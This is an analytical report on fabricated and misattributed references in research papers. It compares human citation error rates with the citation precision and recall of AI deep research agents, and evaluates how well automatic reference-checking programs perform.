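Denny, Barbre and colleagues (2027) did similar work on computing education in *Testing Our Foundations*, a paper for a February 2027 conference. They narrowed 113,588 references in papers published since 2021 to 464 candidates and searched for each by hand. They confirmed 30 hallucinated references in 14 papers. At the field's main conference, the SIGCSE Technical Symposium, the number of hallucinated references rose from 3 in 2025 to 17 in 2026.

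Of the 30 references, 13 were wholly invented. The other 17 each combined a real title with false details, including at least one invented author, and are metadata errors under the terms used here. Topaz's team and Zhao's team looked for titles that don't exist, so they would have counted few, if any, of the 17.

| Audit | Publications | Share with at least one invented reference |
|---|---|---|
| Topaz and colleagues | Open-access biomedical papers, 2025 | 0.22% |
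| Topaz and colleagues | The same, first seven weeks of 2026 | 0.36% |
| Naddaf and Quill | Five large publishers, 2025 | 1.6% |
| Sakai and colleagues | Three language technology conferences, 2025 | 2.6% |
| Denny and colleagues | SIGCSE Technical Symposium, 2026 | 2.3% |

All five figures are probably too low, because each audit looked closely at only some of the references, and the people checking by hand gave authors the benefit of the doubt.

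### A few fakes in many papers

Topaz told Retraction Watch that 91% of the affected papers in his audit had only one or two fabricated references. This matches the counts CIDRAP reports, which are 2,564 papers with one or two and 246 with three or more. The papers with one or two must contain between 63% and 82% of all the fabricated references, so most fabricated references appear in lists that are otherwise real. In an extreme case, a paper on urinary surgery had 18 fabricated references out of 30. All 18 were on its narrow subject and attributed to real urologists.

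Zhao and colleagues found much the same in three of their four archives. On arXiv, the share of papers with up to a tenth of their references unmatched rose by 3.6 percentage points, while the share with half or more unmatched rose by only 0.1 points. They conclude that "a few bad apples" can't explain the problem.

SSRN is a partial exception. Its lightly affected group grew by 7.4 points and its heavily affected group by 2.0. But a heavily affected paper has at least five times the share of unmatched references that a lightly affected one has, so if their reference lists are similar in length, the heavily affected group still added more unmatched references.

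A reader who looks up only a handful of a paper's references will usually miss a single invented one. A familiar author's name doesn't show that a reference is real, either. When invented references named real researchers, those researchers had on average 69% more publications than the people named in comparable real references.

### What the audits can't show about cause

Neither large audit observed how any reference was written. Topaz's team links the sharp rise in fabricated references to language models because of its timing. The models became widely available in late 2022 and 2023, papers take 100 to 200 days from submission to publication, and the rise began in mid-2024. But a paper submitted when ChatGPT was released in November 2022 would have been published by about June 2023, so publication delays explain the date only if most authors adopted the models a year or so after the release.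 The team doesn't rule out that PubMed Central changed which journals it includes, or that paper mills, businesses that sell fraudulent manuscripts, became more active. Paper mills can also use language models, so these two explanations overlap. In one surgical journal, the same two authors appeared on 11 papers that contained 15 fabricated references in total.

Zhao and colleagues also date the steepest rise to mid-2024. They suggest that AI search and research agents that supply citations automatically may have caused it, but they didn't test this. They also estimated, from the wording of each arXiv paper's abstract, how much a language model had contributed to it. Subfields with more AI-assisted writing had more unmatched references (a correlation of 0.44), and the same was true of individual papers. This doesn't show that models produced the fake references, because authors in a hurry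 might both use models more and check references less.

The affected authors were also less experienced. On arXiv, last authors on affected papers had published 62% fewer papers by the end of 2022 than those on similar papers.

The hand-checked audit by Denny and colleagues is better evidence. They applied the same procedure to papers from 2021 onwards, and every reference they could confirm as hallucinated was in a paper from 2025 or 2026. If carelessness alone were the cause, some would have appeared in earlier papers too.

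A researcher may cite an invented reference without having used a language model. Sakai and colleagues point out that authors copy references from Google Scholar and reference managers, where entries may already be invented. Occasionally an author confirms that a model was the source. The computer scientist Guillaume Cabanac found a dental journal citing a garbled version of one of his preprints, supposedly published in Nature. A co-author of the dental paper told Naddaf and Quill that the corrupted citation came from a language model's suggestion and had slipped in during drafting.

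### What moderators and journals miss

Volunteer moderators screen submissions to arXiv with help from software. Zhao and colleagues obtained 30,981 manuscripts that the moderators had rejected. By August 2025, about 2.2% of the references in the rejected manuscripts were probably invented, more than four times the rate in accepted ones. But moderators accept far more manuscripts than they reject, and the researchers estimate that 78.8% of non-existent references get through. Moderators don't set out to check reference lists, so this estimate reflects how little general screening helps, and doesn't measure how well a dedicated check would work.

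Peer review seems to remove few of the rest. Zhao and colleagues took 2,241 bioRxiv preprints with unmatched references and checked their published versions in PubMed Central, where 85.3% of the probable fakes remained. This sample includes only preprints that a journal accepted, so it leaves out any that editors rejected because of their references and understates what journals catch.

Other evidence suggests that some journals catch many fake references before publication. Alison Johnston, who co-edits the *Review of International Political Economy*, told Naddaf and Quill that she had rejected a quarter of about 100 submissions in January 2026 because of fake references. Grounded AI's chief executive said the company's software flags about ten times as many citations in submissions as in published work. He has a commercial interest in the claim, but it is consistent with Johnston's experience.

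A journal's prestige is a poor guide to how many invented references it contains. In Zhao and colleagues' PubMed Central sample, the most influential tenth of journals had clearly fewer probable fakes, and the least influential tenth had more. Among the journals in between, the rate varied from 0.11% to 0.24% with no consistent trend.

### Penalties

In May 2026 Thomas Dietterich, who chairs arXiv's computer science section, announced a one-year ban for authors whose submissions contain "incontrovertible evidence" that they didn't check a model's output. Such evidence includes invented references and leftover chatbot comments. ETV Bharat (2026) reports that a single offence is enough. A moderator must flag the paper and a section chair must confirm the evidence. Authors can appeal. After the ban, they can post a paper on arXiv only if a peer-reviewed journal or conference has accepted it.

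Tay, a librarian at Singapore Management University, notes that Dietterich set out the rule in a thread on X rather than on a formal arXiv page, though he also explained it in an interview with Nature. Times Higher Education reported one reaction in *Ban for authors submitting AI content ‘welcome but unenforceable’*. Enforcement depends on someone noticing the invented references, and Zhao and colleagues estimate that most of them passed moderation in 2025.

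arXiv has since turned to limiting volume. Gault (2026) reports that submissions had doubled in two years and that moderators were struggling to keep up. From 1 October 2026 each author may submit at most two papers a month, according to the Chinese news outlet 澎湃新闻 (2026), which cites Nature. arXiv still received 42,000 new papers that month, as Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026) reports. The cap may give moderators more time per paper, but it does nothing directly about references.

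Conferences and publishers differ in how strict they are. The organisers of ICLR 2026, a machine learning conference, rejected every submission in which they confirmed a hallucinated reference, but wouldn't tell Naddaf and Quill how many there were. They worked with GPTZero, which sells AI-detection software and says it screened more than 700,000 citations and flagged 9,000 for people to check. The ACM, the computing society whose library Denny and colleagues searched, says integrity problems caused by AI may lead to retraction.

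Sakai and colleagues argue against automatic penalties for fake references, because an author may have copied one from elsewhere. They would prefer that authors run checking software before submitting. Among the large publishers, Springer Nature says it withdraws submissions with hallucinated references, while Sage and Taylor & Francis may ask for a revision if the errors don't affect the conclusions.

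Editors disagree most about papers already in print. In a commentary published with the Lancet audit, Howard Bauchner and Frederick Rivara, former editors of two leading medical journals, argue that any paper with a hallucinated reference should be retracted, since its authors are responsible for all of it. David Resnik, who studies research integrity at the US National Institutes of Health, told Retraction Watch that the decision should depend on how the paper uses the reference. Topaz agrees, and thinks a correction is enough for one or two incidental fake references.

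The disagreement is about whether one invented reference is evidence about the rest of the paper. Bauchner and Rivara's rule would deter careless authors, but journals would also have to retract many papers whose findings don't depend on the invented reference. When Topaz's team finished its audit in February 2026, publishers had issued no correction, retraction or other notice for 98.4% of the affected papers.

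### Reports outside the journals

Government and institutional reports don't go through journal peer review, and no index covers them well enough for an audit like Zhao's, so the evidence consists of cases people happened to notice. In late 2025, Retraction Watch found at least 14 fake references in a World Bank paper on obesity trends. The same year, journalists found citations to nonexistent studies in the US government's "Make America Healthy Again" report on children's health. These cases show that invented references reach official documents, but they don't give a rate, because nobody has counted how many such reports are free of them.

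## How often does a real source fail to support the claim?

Human authors also cite real sources for claims those sources don't support, so a misattribution rate for AI text means little without a human rate for comparison. The best figures for human authors come from medicine, where researchers have compared citations with their sources since the 1980s.

### How often human authors get their sources wrong

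The medical studies call each use of a source in the text a "quotation", even when it is a paraphrase. Checkers sample quotations from published articles, read the cited works and grade errors as major or minor. In a major error, the source doesn't support the quotation at all. A minor error gets a detail wrong without invalidating the point. *Systematic review and meta-analysis of quotation inaccuracy in medicine* (Baethge and Jergas, 2025) gives an example of each from a 1985 study by De Lacey and colleagues. In the major error, authors stated that immediate memory span is intact in Korsakoff's syndrome, a severe memory disorder, but cited sources that never mentioned the syndrome. In the minor one, authors wrote of 42 patients where the source described 42 abscesses in 40 patients.

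*Quotation accuracy in medical journal articles* (Jergas and Baethge, 2015) combined the results of 28 studies of quotation accuracy. A 2025 update covers 46 studies and about 32,000 quotations.

| | 2015 analysis | 2025 analysis |
|---|---|---|
| Any error | 25.4% | 16.9% |
| Major errors | 11.9% | 8.0% |
| Minor errors | 11.5% | 7.8% |

The error rate was lower in the 2025 analysis because it counted differently, not because authors had become more careful. Many of the studies had counted errors in quotations but divided by the number of references, and an article uses each reference 1.56 times on average. If an article has 100 references, 156 quotations and 25 errors, the rate is 25% per reference but 16% per quotation. For the 22 studies that reported only the number of references, the 2025 analysis estimated the number of quotations from this average. When Baethge and Jergas recalculated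 the rate for the original 28 studies in the same way, it fell from 25.4% to 17.0%. They found no trend in the error rate for quotations published between 1984 and 2022.

The correction may go too far. The 24 studies that needed no estimate had an average error rate of 21.5%, compared with 12.7% for the 22 that did. However, Mogull (2017), in *Accuracy of cited “facts” in medical research articles*, applied a single definition of error to original research articles only and found a rate of 14.5%. One quotation in six is a reasonable central estimate, and anything from one in seven to one in five is defensible. Individual studies vary much more, and by the 2025 estimate a new study could find a rate anywhere from 5% to 46%.

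Few of the errors were trivial. In a 2020 study of psychiatric articles, Baethge judged 21% of the wrong quotations to be highly important to the article's message and 74% to be of intermediate importance.

This baseline has two gaps that matter for judging AI text. Most of the studies examined original research articles, and few examined literature reviews, which are closer to what deep research agents write. None of the studies counted statements that needed a citation but lacked one.

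### Precision and recall

Citation precision is the share of claim-source pairs in which the source supports the claim. Citation recall is the share of claims that have adequate support from their sources. The two can differ widely, as a report with ten claims shows:

| Claims | Sources cited | Result of the support check |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 6 | One each | All six sources support their claims |
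| 7 | Two | One supports the claim, the other doesn't |
| 8 | One | The source doesn't support the claim |
| 9 and 10 | None | Nothing to check |

The source supports the claim in seven of the report's nine claim-source pairs, so precision is 78%. Seven of the ten claims have adequate support, so recall is 70%. The spare citation on claim 7 lowers only precision, because the claim's other source is enough. Claims 9 and 10 have no citations, so they reduce recall without affecting precision.

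A writer can therefore improve precision without improving the report. Deleting the bad citation from claim 8 raises precision to 7 in 8, or 88%, but claim 8 is still unsupported.

The medical studies measured something close to precision. An error rate of 16.9% corresponds to a precision of about 83%, or 92% if only major errors count. Nobody has measured recall for human authors in this way, so we can't conclude from an AI system's low recall that people do better.

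### Support rates for AI text

In an early test, SourceCheckup compared the statements in chatbots' medical answers with the sources those answers cited, according to *When fluency outpaces provenance*, an article on health misinformation from AI. Some answers with valid links were not fully supported, even when the model had retrieved sources before answering.

"Fully supported" is a demanding standard for a whole answer because one unsupported statement makes the answer fail. If each statement had a 90% chance of support, independently of the others, only about 35% of answers with ten statements would be fully supported. The share of supported statements and the share of fully supported answers are both fair measures, but a reader who confuses them will badly misjudge a system.

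Hirsch and colleagues tested AI-Q, an open-source deep research agent from Nvidia, on the 50 English questions in DeepResearch Bench, a public set of research tasks. Its citation precision was 87.6%, meaning that about one citation in eight failed to support its sentence. Its recall was 64.5%, meaning that more than a third of the sentences that needed a citation lacked adequate support.

AI-Q's precision is in the same range as that of human authors. Its failure rate of 12.4% falls between the human rates for major errors (8.0%) and all errors (16.9%). The comparison is loose because the subjects differ, and experts read the medical articles while a language model judged AI-Q's reports. AI-Q does worse on recall, which a reader who follows only the citations in a report will not notice.

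The same researchers measured recall for three agents on a smaller sample of 20 questions:

| Agent | Models inside it | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| AI-Q | A leading model for planning and writing, a small one for research notes | 58.7% |
| MS-Agent | GPT-5 for the final report, smaller versions for earlier steps | 28.5% |
| TrajectoryKit | gpt-oss-20b, a small open model, at every step | 7.1% |

These agents held the top three places among open-source systems on DeepResearch Bench's ranking in May 2026. TrajectoryKit's reports scored about as well for overall quality as MS-Agent's, so a good quality score doesn't show that the citations are reliable. MS-Agent's recall is low partly because its final reports sometimes cite the numbers of internal notes instead of the sources behind those notes, leaving readers with no source to open.

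*DEER* (Han, Kim and colleagues, 2026) compared a wider range of systems on 50 expert-level report tasks in 13 fields. Its "information integrity" score, out of 10, combines several measures, including whether the cited pages support the claims.

| Model | Neither reasoning nor search | Reasoning only | Reasoning and web search | Deep research mode |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-235B | 1.23 | 1.14 | 5.10 | 6.44 |
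| Claude Opus 4.5 | 2.33 | 2.27 | 6.92 | 5.96 |
| GPT-5.2 | 1.07 | 2.11 | 5.57 | Not tested |
| Gemini 2.5 (Flash without reasoning, Pro with it) | 1.35 | 2.30 | Not tested | 5.90 |
| OpenAI's deep research agent | – | – | – | 6.97 |

Web search made by far the largest difference. Extra reasoning without search barely helped, except for GPT-5.2 and perhaps Gemini, whose two columns also compare different models. The deep research mode didn't consistently improve scores further, since Qwen's rose and Claude's fell. All these models date from 2025, and newer ones may do better. The score is a composite, so 6.97 doesn't mean sources supported 70% of the claims.

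### Where in an agent the errors arise

Hirsch and colleagues traced faulty sentences back through the agent's records to find the step where each went wrong. They first compared the sentence with everything the last component had received. If the sentence matched that material and carried the right citations, they moved back to the component that had produced the material and repeated the comparison. They stopped when they found a mistake or reached an original web page. They also sampled sentences from each component to see how often it made mistakes, including ones that never reached the report.

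For AI-Q, the two measurements look very different:

| Component of AI-Q | Job | Sampled output with a mistake | Share of errors in final reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Searcher, extracts | Copies passages from one page | 3.8% | None listed |
| Searcher, summaries | Condenses all pages found by one search | 62.0% | 0.4% |
| Researcher | Writes notes with citations | 70.8% | 14.8% |
| Planner | Drafts the outline | 22.0% | None listed |
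| Orchestrator | Assembles the final report | 30.9% | 84.7% |

The researcher made mistakes more than twice as often as the orchestrator, but far fewer of the final errors were attributed to it. One reason is that many of its notes never reach the report. Another is the attribution rule, under which each component should ignore uncited material. If the researcher writes an uncited note and the orchestrator uses it, the error is attributed to the orchestrator, even though the researcher left out the citation. The 84.7% figure therefore shows that a developer could have caught most of the errors at the orchestrator, but it overstates how many began there.

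Errors were less common when a component summarised one page at a time. MS-Agent's single-page summaries had errors in 0.9% of sampled sentences, and TrajectoryKit's, written by a small model, had them in 14.9%. AI-Q's summaries of several pages had errors in 62.0%. MS-Agent and AI-Q use different models, so the number of pages may not explain the whole gap between them.

In AI-Q's reports, about 31% of the errors were statements that the component's own material didn't support. The rest were citation faults, where a statement matched the notes but had lost some or all of its citations, or came from a note that never had one. MS-Agent's errors were also mostly citation faults, and only about 11% were unsupported statements. When a sentence has a citation fault and the cited page doesn't support it, a checker may still find support in another source that the agent read.

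In TrajectoryKit's reports, by contrast, 95% of the errors were unsupported statements. When Hirsch and colleagues read examples, they repeatedly found a precise, invented statistic attached to a source that didn't contain it, so searching further for the missing support would usually waste the checker's time. Hirsch and colleagues suspect that the strength of the model matters more than how an agent divides the work, since the three agents have similar designs. Confirming this would require running one agent with several models, which they left to later work.

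They also tried two simple repairs on AI-Q. In one, they gave the orchestrator passages copied from the cited pages instead of the researcher's notes. Recall rose from 64.5% to 69.7% and precision from 87.6% to 94.1%. In the other, they added an instruction not to use information without a citation. Recall was then 69.6% and precision 91.0%. With 50 questions, the standard errors on recall were three to four points, so the five-point gains in recall could be due to chance. The 6.5-point gain in precision with copied passages is somewhat better evidence that they help.

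### How counting rules change the score

Two checkers can read the same report with equal care and publish very different numbers. Suppose that, in the ten-claim report above, the sources for claims 1 and 2 turn out to support only part of each claim, and the source for claim 3 is behind a paywall. The scores then depend on how strict the rules are:

| Rules | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Partial support passes; unreachable pages and uncited claims don't count | 6 of 8 (75%) | 6 of 7 (86%) |
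| The same, but partial support fails | 4 of 8 (50%) | 4 of 7 (57%) |
| The same, and unreachable pages also fail | 4 of 9 (44%) | 4 of 8 (50%) |
| The same, and uncited claims also count | 4 of 9 (44%) | 4 of 10 (40%) |

Recall falls from 86% to 40% without a single change to the report.

How a checker counts partial support makes a large difference in real data too. In the 2025 medical analysis, minor errors were almost as common as major ones, so ignoring them would roughly halve the measured error rate. Some cases also depend on how literally the checker reads the sentence. Jergas and Baethge describe a sentence of the form "psychiatrists have long debated X", followed by several references. A strict reader would require a source stating that the debate has been long, but in an earlier study Baethge had accepted references that were examples of the debate. A language model instructed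 to demand explicit support for every part of a sentence would probably reject those references.

**Unreachable pages** include dead links, paywalled articles and sites that block automated visitors. Hirsch and colleagues avoided the problem by using the copies of pages stored in each agent's records. This is a fair test of whether the agent accurately represented what it had read, but a reader who meets a paywall can't repeat it. The researchers also removed any web address that the agent had never retrieved, so a sentence that relied on an invented link counted as unsupported. The medical analyses instead left out references that nobody could trace, so invented sources lower an AI system's score but are excluded from the human baseline.

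**Uncited claims** cause the most trouble, because writers don't repeat a citation after every sentence. Han and colleagues try to recover the intended source from the context. A language model identifies the earlier sentences on which an uncited sentence depends, and the uncited sentence inherits their citations. In symbols, the sources to check for a sentence s are

V(s) = C(s) ∪ C(r₁) ∪ … ∪ C(rₙ),

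where C(s) is the set of citations on the sentence itself and r₁ to rₙ are the earlier sentences on which it depends.

In their example, a sentence gives the efficiency of a type of solar cell and cites a source. The next sentence explains the efficiency by the layering of materials and inherits that source. So does a sentence in the following paragraph, which predicts that solar farms will need less land. An inherited source must still support the claim, so if it covers only efficiency, the prediction about land counts as unsupported.

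The last sentence in the example says the panels can survive a Category 4 hurricane. It depends on nothing earlier and has no source, so the software classes it as unverifiable and leaves it out of the support check. A careful reader would most want to check this claim. Han and colleagues also score how well evidence covers the report, which may penalise such a sentence, but a figure for citation support alone would not reflect it.

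All the 2026 studies used a language model as the judge, and its mistakes affect the score. The model Hirsch and colleagues used to classify errors agreed with human annotators on 76% of 50 sentences.

Some evaluations score a report's evidence without measuring how often its sources support its claims. In *CompareDR*, Wu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) collected 360 reports from nine systems on 40 tasks in Chinese and English. Evidence makes up 30% of each report's total score, but the judging model requests a check only for claims that could affect its verdict. The checking software opens the cited page first and, if necessary, runs a limited search of its own, so a claim can pass because of evidence that the report never cited. Wu and colleagues report that their method agreed with human preferences in 69 of 80 pairs of reports. This is good evidence that the method can pick the report people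 prefer, but people may prefer a report without having checked its citations.

*Assessing Web Search Credibility and Response Groundedness in Chat Assistants* (2025) splits answers from GPT-4o, GPT-5, Perplexity and Qwen Chat into small units and compares each with the cited evidence. It also rates the credibility of the sources. These ratings make it possible to detect when an assistant accurately repeats a conspiracy website, but the result then depends on the ratings chosen.

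### What misattributions look like

The most familiar misattribution is a dropped qualifier, such as the medication in the walking example. A similar error is applying a finding to the wrong population. If a trial enrolled hospital patients over 70 and the report cites it for "adults", every number may match the source even though the claim covers far more people than the trial studied. Software that looks for matching figures is likely to miss both errors.

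Citing a review for a finding from a primary study is a milder fault, and researchers disagree about whether it counts as an error. Baethge and Jergas call this a secondary quotation and put its frequency at 5.3%. They give three reasons why many researchers count it as an error: readers don't find the original data in the cited work, credit for the results goes to the review instead of the primary study, and secondary quotations are themselves often wrong. In the 2015 analysis, excluding secondary quotations lowered the total error rate from 25.4% to 21.5%.

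Secondary quotations also complicate the comparison between people and AI, because the tests of AI systems treat them more leniently than the human baseline does. If the cited source is a review that states the finding, a program that compares the sentence with the cited page will pass the citation, but many of the medical studies would have counted it as an error.

Other misattributions arise when a claim and its citation become separated during writing. Baethge and Jergas note that authors may revise a manuscript without updating its references, so a correct citation ends up beside a sentence it never supported. They advise authors to put each reference directly after its claim rather than at the end of the paragraph. Deep research agents also revise their drafts in several rounds. Hirsch and colleagues traced one error to a searcher agent that invented a claim, which the researcher and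 orchestrator agents then repeated faithfully. In another case, the researcher agent invented a claim, and the orchestrator made it more general but kept the citations. This makes the error harder to spot because a vague sentence seems compatible with almost any source on the subject.

Some papers are often misquoted. Jergas and Baethge describe a study of 150 citations of one hand surgery article, 53 of which were seriously wrong. In another study, only 13 of 32 citations of a 1973 anaesthesia paper agreed with it completely. Researchers may have chosen these papers because they already knew of the problem, so we can't use the figures to estimate the error rate for typical papers. They do show how often a false version of a finding can appear in print. Baethge and Jergas warn that AI systems that depend on the published record may repeat such errors. They also suggest that their estimate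 may be one of the last to be largely unaffected by AI.

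## How well does automatic reference checking work?

Judging whether a source supports a claim takes a reader who understands both, but software can check whether the source exists by comparing the reference with records in bibliographic databases. Several free programs do this within seconds or minutes. The better ones find most faulty references, but they also flag many sound ones. When faults are rare, the false flags far outnumber the true ones.

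### From a PDF to a verdict

*HalluCiteChecker* (Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe, 2026) divides reference checking into extracting the references from a document, recognising the parts of each one and matching them against a database. The program of the same name took an average of 7.2 seconds per paper on a recent laptop, including 6.2 seconds for extraction. A PDF records where characters sit on the page, not where a reference begins and ends, so extraction can drop the spaces between words or split a reference that runs over a page break. A program that then searches for half a title won't find the cited work.

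Reading the references from a publisher's data files instead causes other errors. Denny and colleagues examined 828 references whose listed authors didn't seem to match those of the cited paper. The largest group, 229 references, was correct in the PDF but garbled in the publisher's data. For instance, the surname Chesñevar had become "Ches nevar".

HalluCiteChecker uses a small trained model to label each word in a reference as author, title, journal, page and so on. Fixed rules work poorly because citation styles order these parts differently and authors leave some out. Committee reports are especially awkward. Denny and colleagues found the same curriculum report cited under "CC Taskforce" in one paper and under four named authors in another.

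The program then searches for the cited work. CheckIfExist, a free web tool (Abbonato, 2026), requests three candidate records from Crossref and tries Semantic Scholar if Crossref returns none. HalluCiteChecker searches stored copies of arXiv, DBLP and the ACL Anthology, a collection of language technology papers. It sends nothing over the internet, which protects confidential manuscripts, but it probably won't find a history book. Wider databases have gaps too. Crossref may lack preprints, regional journals and older publications (Abbonato, 2026). Janse van Rensburg (2025), in *AI-Powered Citation Auditing*, had similar trouble finding theses, technical reports, works in languages other than English and papers from the previous three to six months.

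When the search returns a record, the program measures how closely the titles agree. The usual measure is the Levenshtein distance, the smallest number of single-character insertions, deletions and substitutions that turn one title into the other. For titles a and b,

similarity(a, b) = 1 − distance(a, b) / length of the longer title.

HalluCiteChecker sets its threshold for title similarity at 0.9. Suppose a database holds an article called "Walking and blood pressure in adults with mild hypertension" (an invented title of 59 characters). A reference that ends in "hypotension" is two edits away and scores 0.97, so it passes despite naming the opposite condition. If the record also includes the subtitle ": a randomised trial" and an otherwise correct reference leaves it out, the 20 missing characters lower the score to 0.75 and the program flags the reference. Denny and colleagues reduced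 this problem by comparing each reference with the full title, the main title and the subtitle separately.

HalluCiteChecker compares only titles because, as Sakai and colleagues explain, authors' names often appear as initials or end in "et al.", writers abbreviate journal names, and many references have no DOI. But a title check can't catch a reference that gives a real title with false authors. In one such reference that Denny and colleagues found, the title and conference were right, but all four authors were wrong and no paper began on the page given. Of the 30 hallucinated references they confirmed, 17 had real titles, so a program that compared only titles would have caught at most 13.

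CheckIfExist also compares authors. When the titles are more than 80% similar but fewer than 90% of the record's authors appear in the reference, it computes a score out of 100:

score = title similarity − ½ × (100 − author similarity).

A reference with a perfect title and half the authors scores 100 − 25 = 75. The program then subtracts penalties, including 10 to 20 points for each author who seems invented. Unless the program makes an exception for "et al.", a correct reference that names one of six authors scores 58.

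If the best score is below 70, or if anything doesn't match, CheckIfExist also queries Semantic Scholar and OpenAlex and compares the author lists. The published pseudocode confirms an author only if all three databases list them, and flags every other author as a possible fabrication. If one database lacks the paper, the program would flag all of the paper's real authors. The accompanying text describes a milder rule that flags authors who appear in only one database.

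RefChecker searches the web for references it can't match in databases, and this can find works that the databases lack. Russinovich, Siva Kumar and Salem (2026) used it in *Phantom References* to audit computer science conferences. They call a reference hallucinated only if the work doesn't exist or the author list is substantially wrong. They ignore differences in year and venue, which often arise because an author cites the preprint of a paper that later appeared at a conference.

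Other checkers classify references differently. The checker in *CiteAudit* labels a reference fake if its title, authors, identifier, venue or year is inconsistent with the record, though it tolerates some differences between a preprint and its published version. The checker in *Source or It Didn't Happen* (2026) has three possible verdicts instead of two, and puts blog posts, code repositories and forum threads in a separate class so that it doesn't treat them as missing papers.

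### Five programs on the same references

*Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations* (Badalova and Mayr, 2026) tested five free programs on three scholarly documents. Badalova and Mayr had checked all 104 references by hand and found 33 problematic and 71 sound. The problems included works they couldn't find, wrong titles, mismatched authors or venues, and faulty DOIs.

| Program | Faulty references caught (of 33) | Sound references flagged (of 71) | Sensitivity | Specificity |
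|---|---|---|---|---|
| RefChecker | 32 | 36 | 97% | 49% |
| CheckIfExist | 31 | 34 | 94% | 52% |
| Hallucinator | 29 | 28 | 88% | 61% |
| HalRef | 24 | 53 | 73% | 25% |
| HalluCiteChecker | 18 | 20 | 55% | 72% |

RefChecker missed one faulty reference but flagged half of the sound ones. HalluCiteChecker raised the fewest false flags but missed nearly half of the faulty references, as expected of a program that compares only titles. HalRef flagged 73% of the faulty references and 75% of the sound ones, so its flags did not help separate the two. It is built for papers in the format of one group of conferences, which may partly explain the result.

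### When faults are rare

Nearly a third of the references in this test were faulty, and most reference lists are much better than that. The share of flags that are right depends on p, the share of references that are faulty:

share right = (sensitivity × p) / (sensitivity × p + (1 − specificity) × (1 − p)).

If 10 of 1,000 references are faulty, a program with RefChecker's rates would flag about 10 faulty references and about 500 of the 990 sound ones, so only about 2% of its flags would be right. HalluCiteChecker would give a reader far fewer flags to look up, 5 or 6 on faulty references and about 280 on sound ones, but again only about 2% would be right.

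A pass from RefChecker would be much more informative than a flag. Of the about 488 references it would pass, fewer than one on average would be faulty. The reader could then look up only the other 512 by hand, which would roughly halve the work.

One percent is a high estimate for the share of references in published papers that cite invented works, since Zhao and colleagues put it at 0.2% to 0.4% in three of their four archives. Wrong details are much more common. Abbonato cites studies in which 25% to 54% of references had at least one inaccuracy. If 25% of references had an inaccuracy, about 39% of RefChecker's flags would be right.

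Denny and colleagues found a similar result when they audited real papers for invented references. Their software flagged 1,517 references, 1,278 for mismatched authors and 239 because it found no matching title. The researchers confirmed that 30 of these (2%) were hallucinations. In 450 of the author mismatches, the software had compared the reference with the wrong work, such as a paper with a title similar to that of the cited blog post. About 200 others had ordinary mistakes in the author list, mostly missing names.

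### Why the small test may not carry over

Badalova and Mayr's test is too small to give precise rates. With only 33 faulty references, RefChecker's result is compatible with a true sensitivity anywhere from about 85% to over 99%. Even that range is too narrow, because 26 of the 33 came from one document. If that document's faults were unusually easy or hard to find, all five sensitivities would be skewed. The researchers also chose documents that contained hallucinated citations, and the sound references in such documents may be unusual too.

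The programs weren't tested on equal terms. Some read PDFs, while others could take BibTeX records and so avoid extraction errors. HalluCiteChecker lost marks for missing wrong venues, which it isn't designed to detect. RefChecker reports errors, warnings and suggested corrections as well as judging whether a reference is hallucinated, and the paper doesn't explain which of these counted as a flag.

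Russinovich and colleagues report that their audit usually classed fewer than 1% of references as likely hallucinations. A program that flagged half of all sound references as hallucinated couldn't produce that figure, so Badalova and Mayr most likely counted milder warnings that the audit ignored. If only "likely hallucination" verdicts count, RefChecker's specificity may therefore be above 99% for conference papers, but its sensitivity could be well below 97%. The figure of about 500 false flags applies to someone who investigates everything the program reports.

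A strict rule can work even when fake references are extremely rare. The Lancet audit required both a mismatched identifier and a missing title before flagging a reference. Based on the precision CIDRAP reports, it raised only about 360 false flags among 97 million references. However, such a rule also misses an unknown number of fakes.

### A larger test with cleaner references

For *HALLMARK*, Kim, Brendel and Reizinger (2026) built a test set of 2,526 BibTeX entries with 14 kinds of fault, from invalid DOIs to titles that differ from a real one by a word or two. They tested a simple DOI lookup, language models with and without database access, and their own program, bibtex-updater. The table gives some of their results from May and September 2026 on 1,119 of the entries. The last column applies the formula above to a list in which 1% of references are faulty.

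| Checker | Sensitivity | Specificity | Share of flags right at 1% faulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| DOI lookup only | 22% | 96% | 5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, from memory | 48% | 95% | 9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, from memory | 92% | 84% | 5% |
| GPT-5.1, from memory | 84% | 59% | 2% |
| GPT-5.1 with database searches | 97% | 52% | 2% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2, from memory | 91% | 30% | 1% |
| bibtex-updater | 82% | 95% | 14% |
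| bibtex-updater, then Claude Sonnet 4.6 for uncertain entries | 99% | 96% | 21% |

Letting GPT-5.1 search databases raised its sensitivity but also led to more false flags. Kim and colleagues explain that the model tended to flag an entry as soon as one search found nothing. The combination in the last row avoids this by asking a model only about entries that bibtex-updater couldn't settle. Kim and colleagues call the combination's result an upper bound because they developed bibtex-updater alongside the list of faults it had to find.

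Even with the best checker in the table, four out of five flags would be false, and real reference lists are harder to check than the test entries. The test used BibTeX entries, which need no extraction. Kim and colleagues also kept a sound entry only if they had found its title in at least two databases, which rules out most of the reports, books and obscure articles that cause false flags. Nearly all the sound entries were papers from major machine learning conferences between 2021 and 2023, which the models may remember from training. Most of the models flagged too many papers published after their training data ended.

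The ranking also changed with the definition of a hallucination. When Kim and colleagues stopped counting real works with inaccurate details as hallucinations, a different checker came first. A conference that wants to reject papers for invented references therefore needs a different checker, or at least a different setting, from an author who wants to fix errors in a bibliography.

### What developers claim

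Developers' own tests usually measure sensitivity alone, or measure it in a way that favours their program. Kim and colleagues point out that CheckIfExist has no published accuracy figures, although Abbonato says she tuned its thresholds on valid references and known hallucinations. Sakai and colleagues report that HalluCiteChecker finds the invented references from their own earlier audit of a language technology conference. That audit matched titles in much the same way, so the test left out any fakes that this method misses. *Hallucination Detector* (2026) tests a checker on 100 confirmed fakes and no sound references, so a program could pass by flagging every reference.

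The checker in *CiteAudit* was 97.2% accurate, according to The Decoder's *Hallucinated references are passing peer review at top AI conferences*. Accuracy counts missed faults and false alarms together, so it depends on the mix of references. In the benchmark's real-world part, 2,889 of the 3,356 references are sound, so a program that flagged nothing would be 86% accurate. If the checker's sensitivity and specificity were both 97.2%, about a quarter of its flags would be right in a list where 1% of the references are faulty. That would be far better than the results of the five free programs, but the same developers built both the checker and the test. They also ran the commercial detector GPTZero on the fakes in both parts of the benchmark, and it caught 72% of them in each. The Decoder adds that GPT-5.2 flagged nearly half of the legitimate references.

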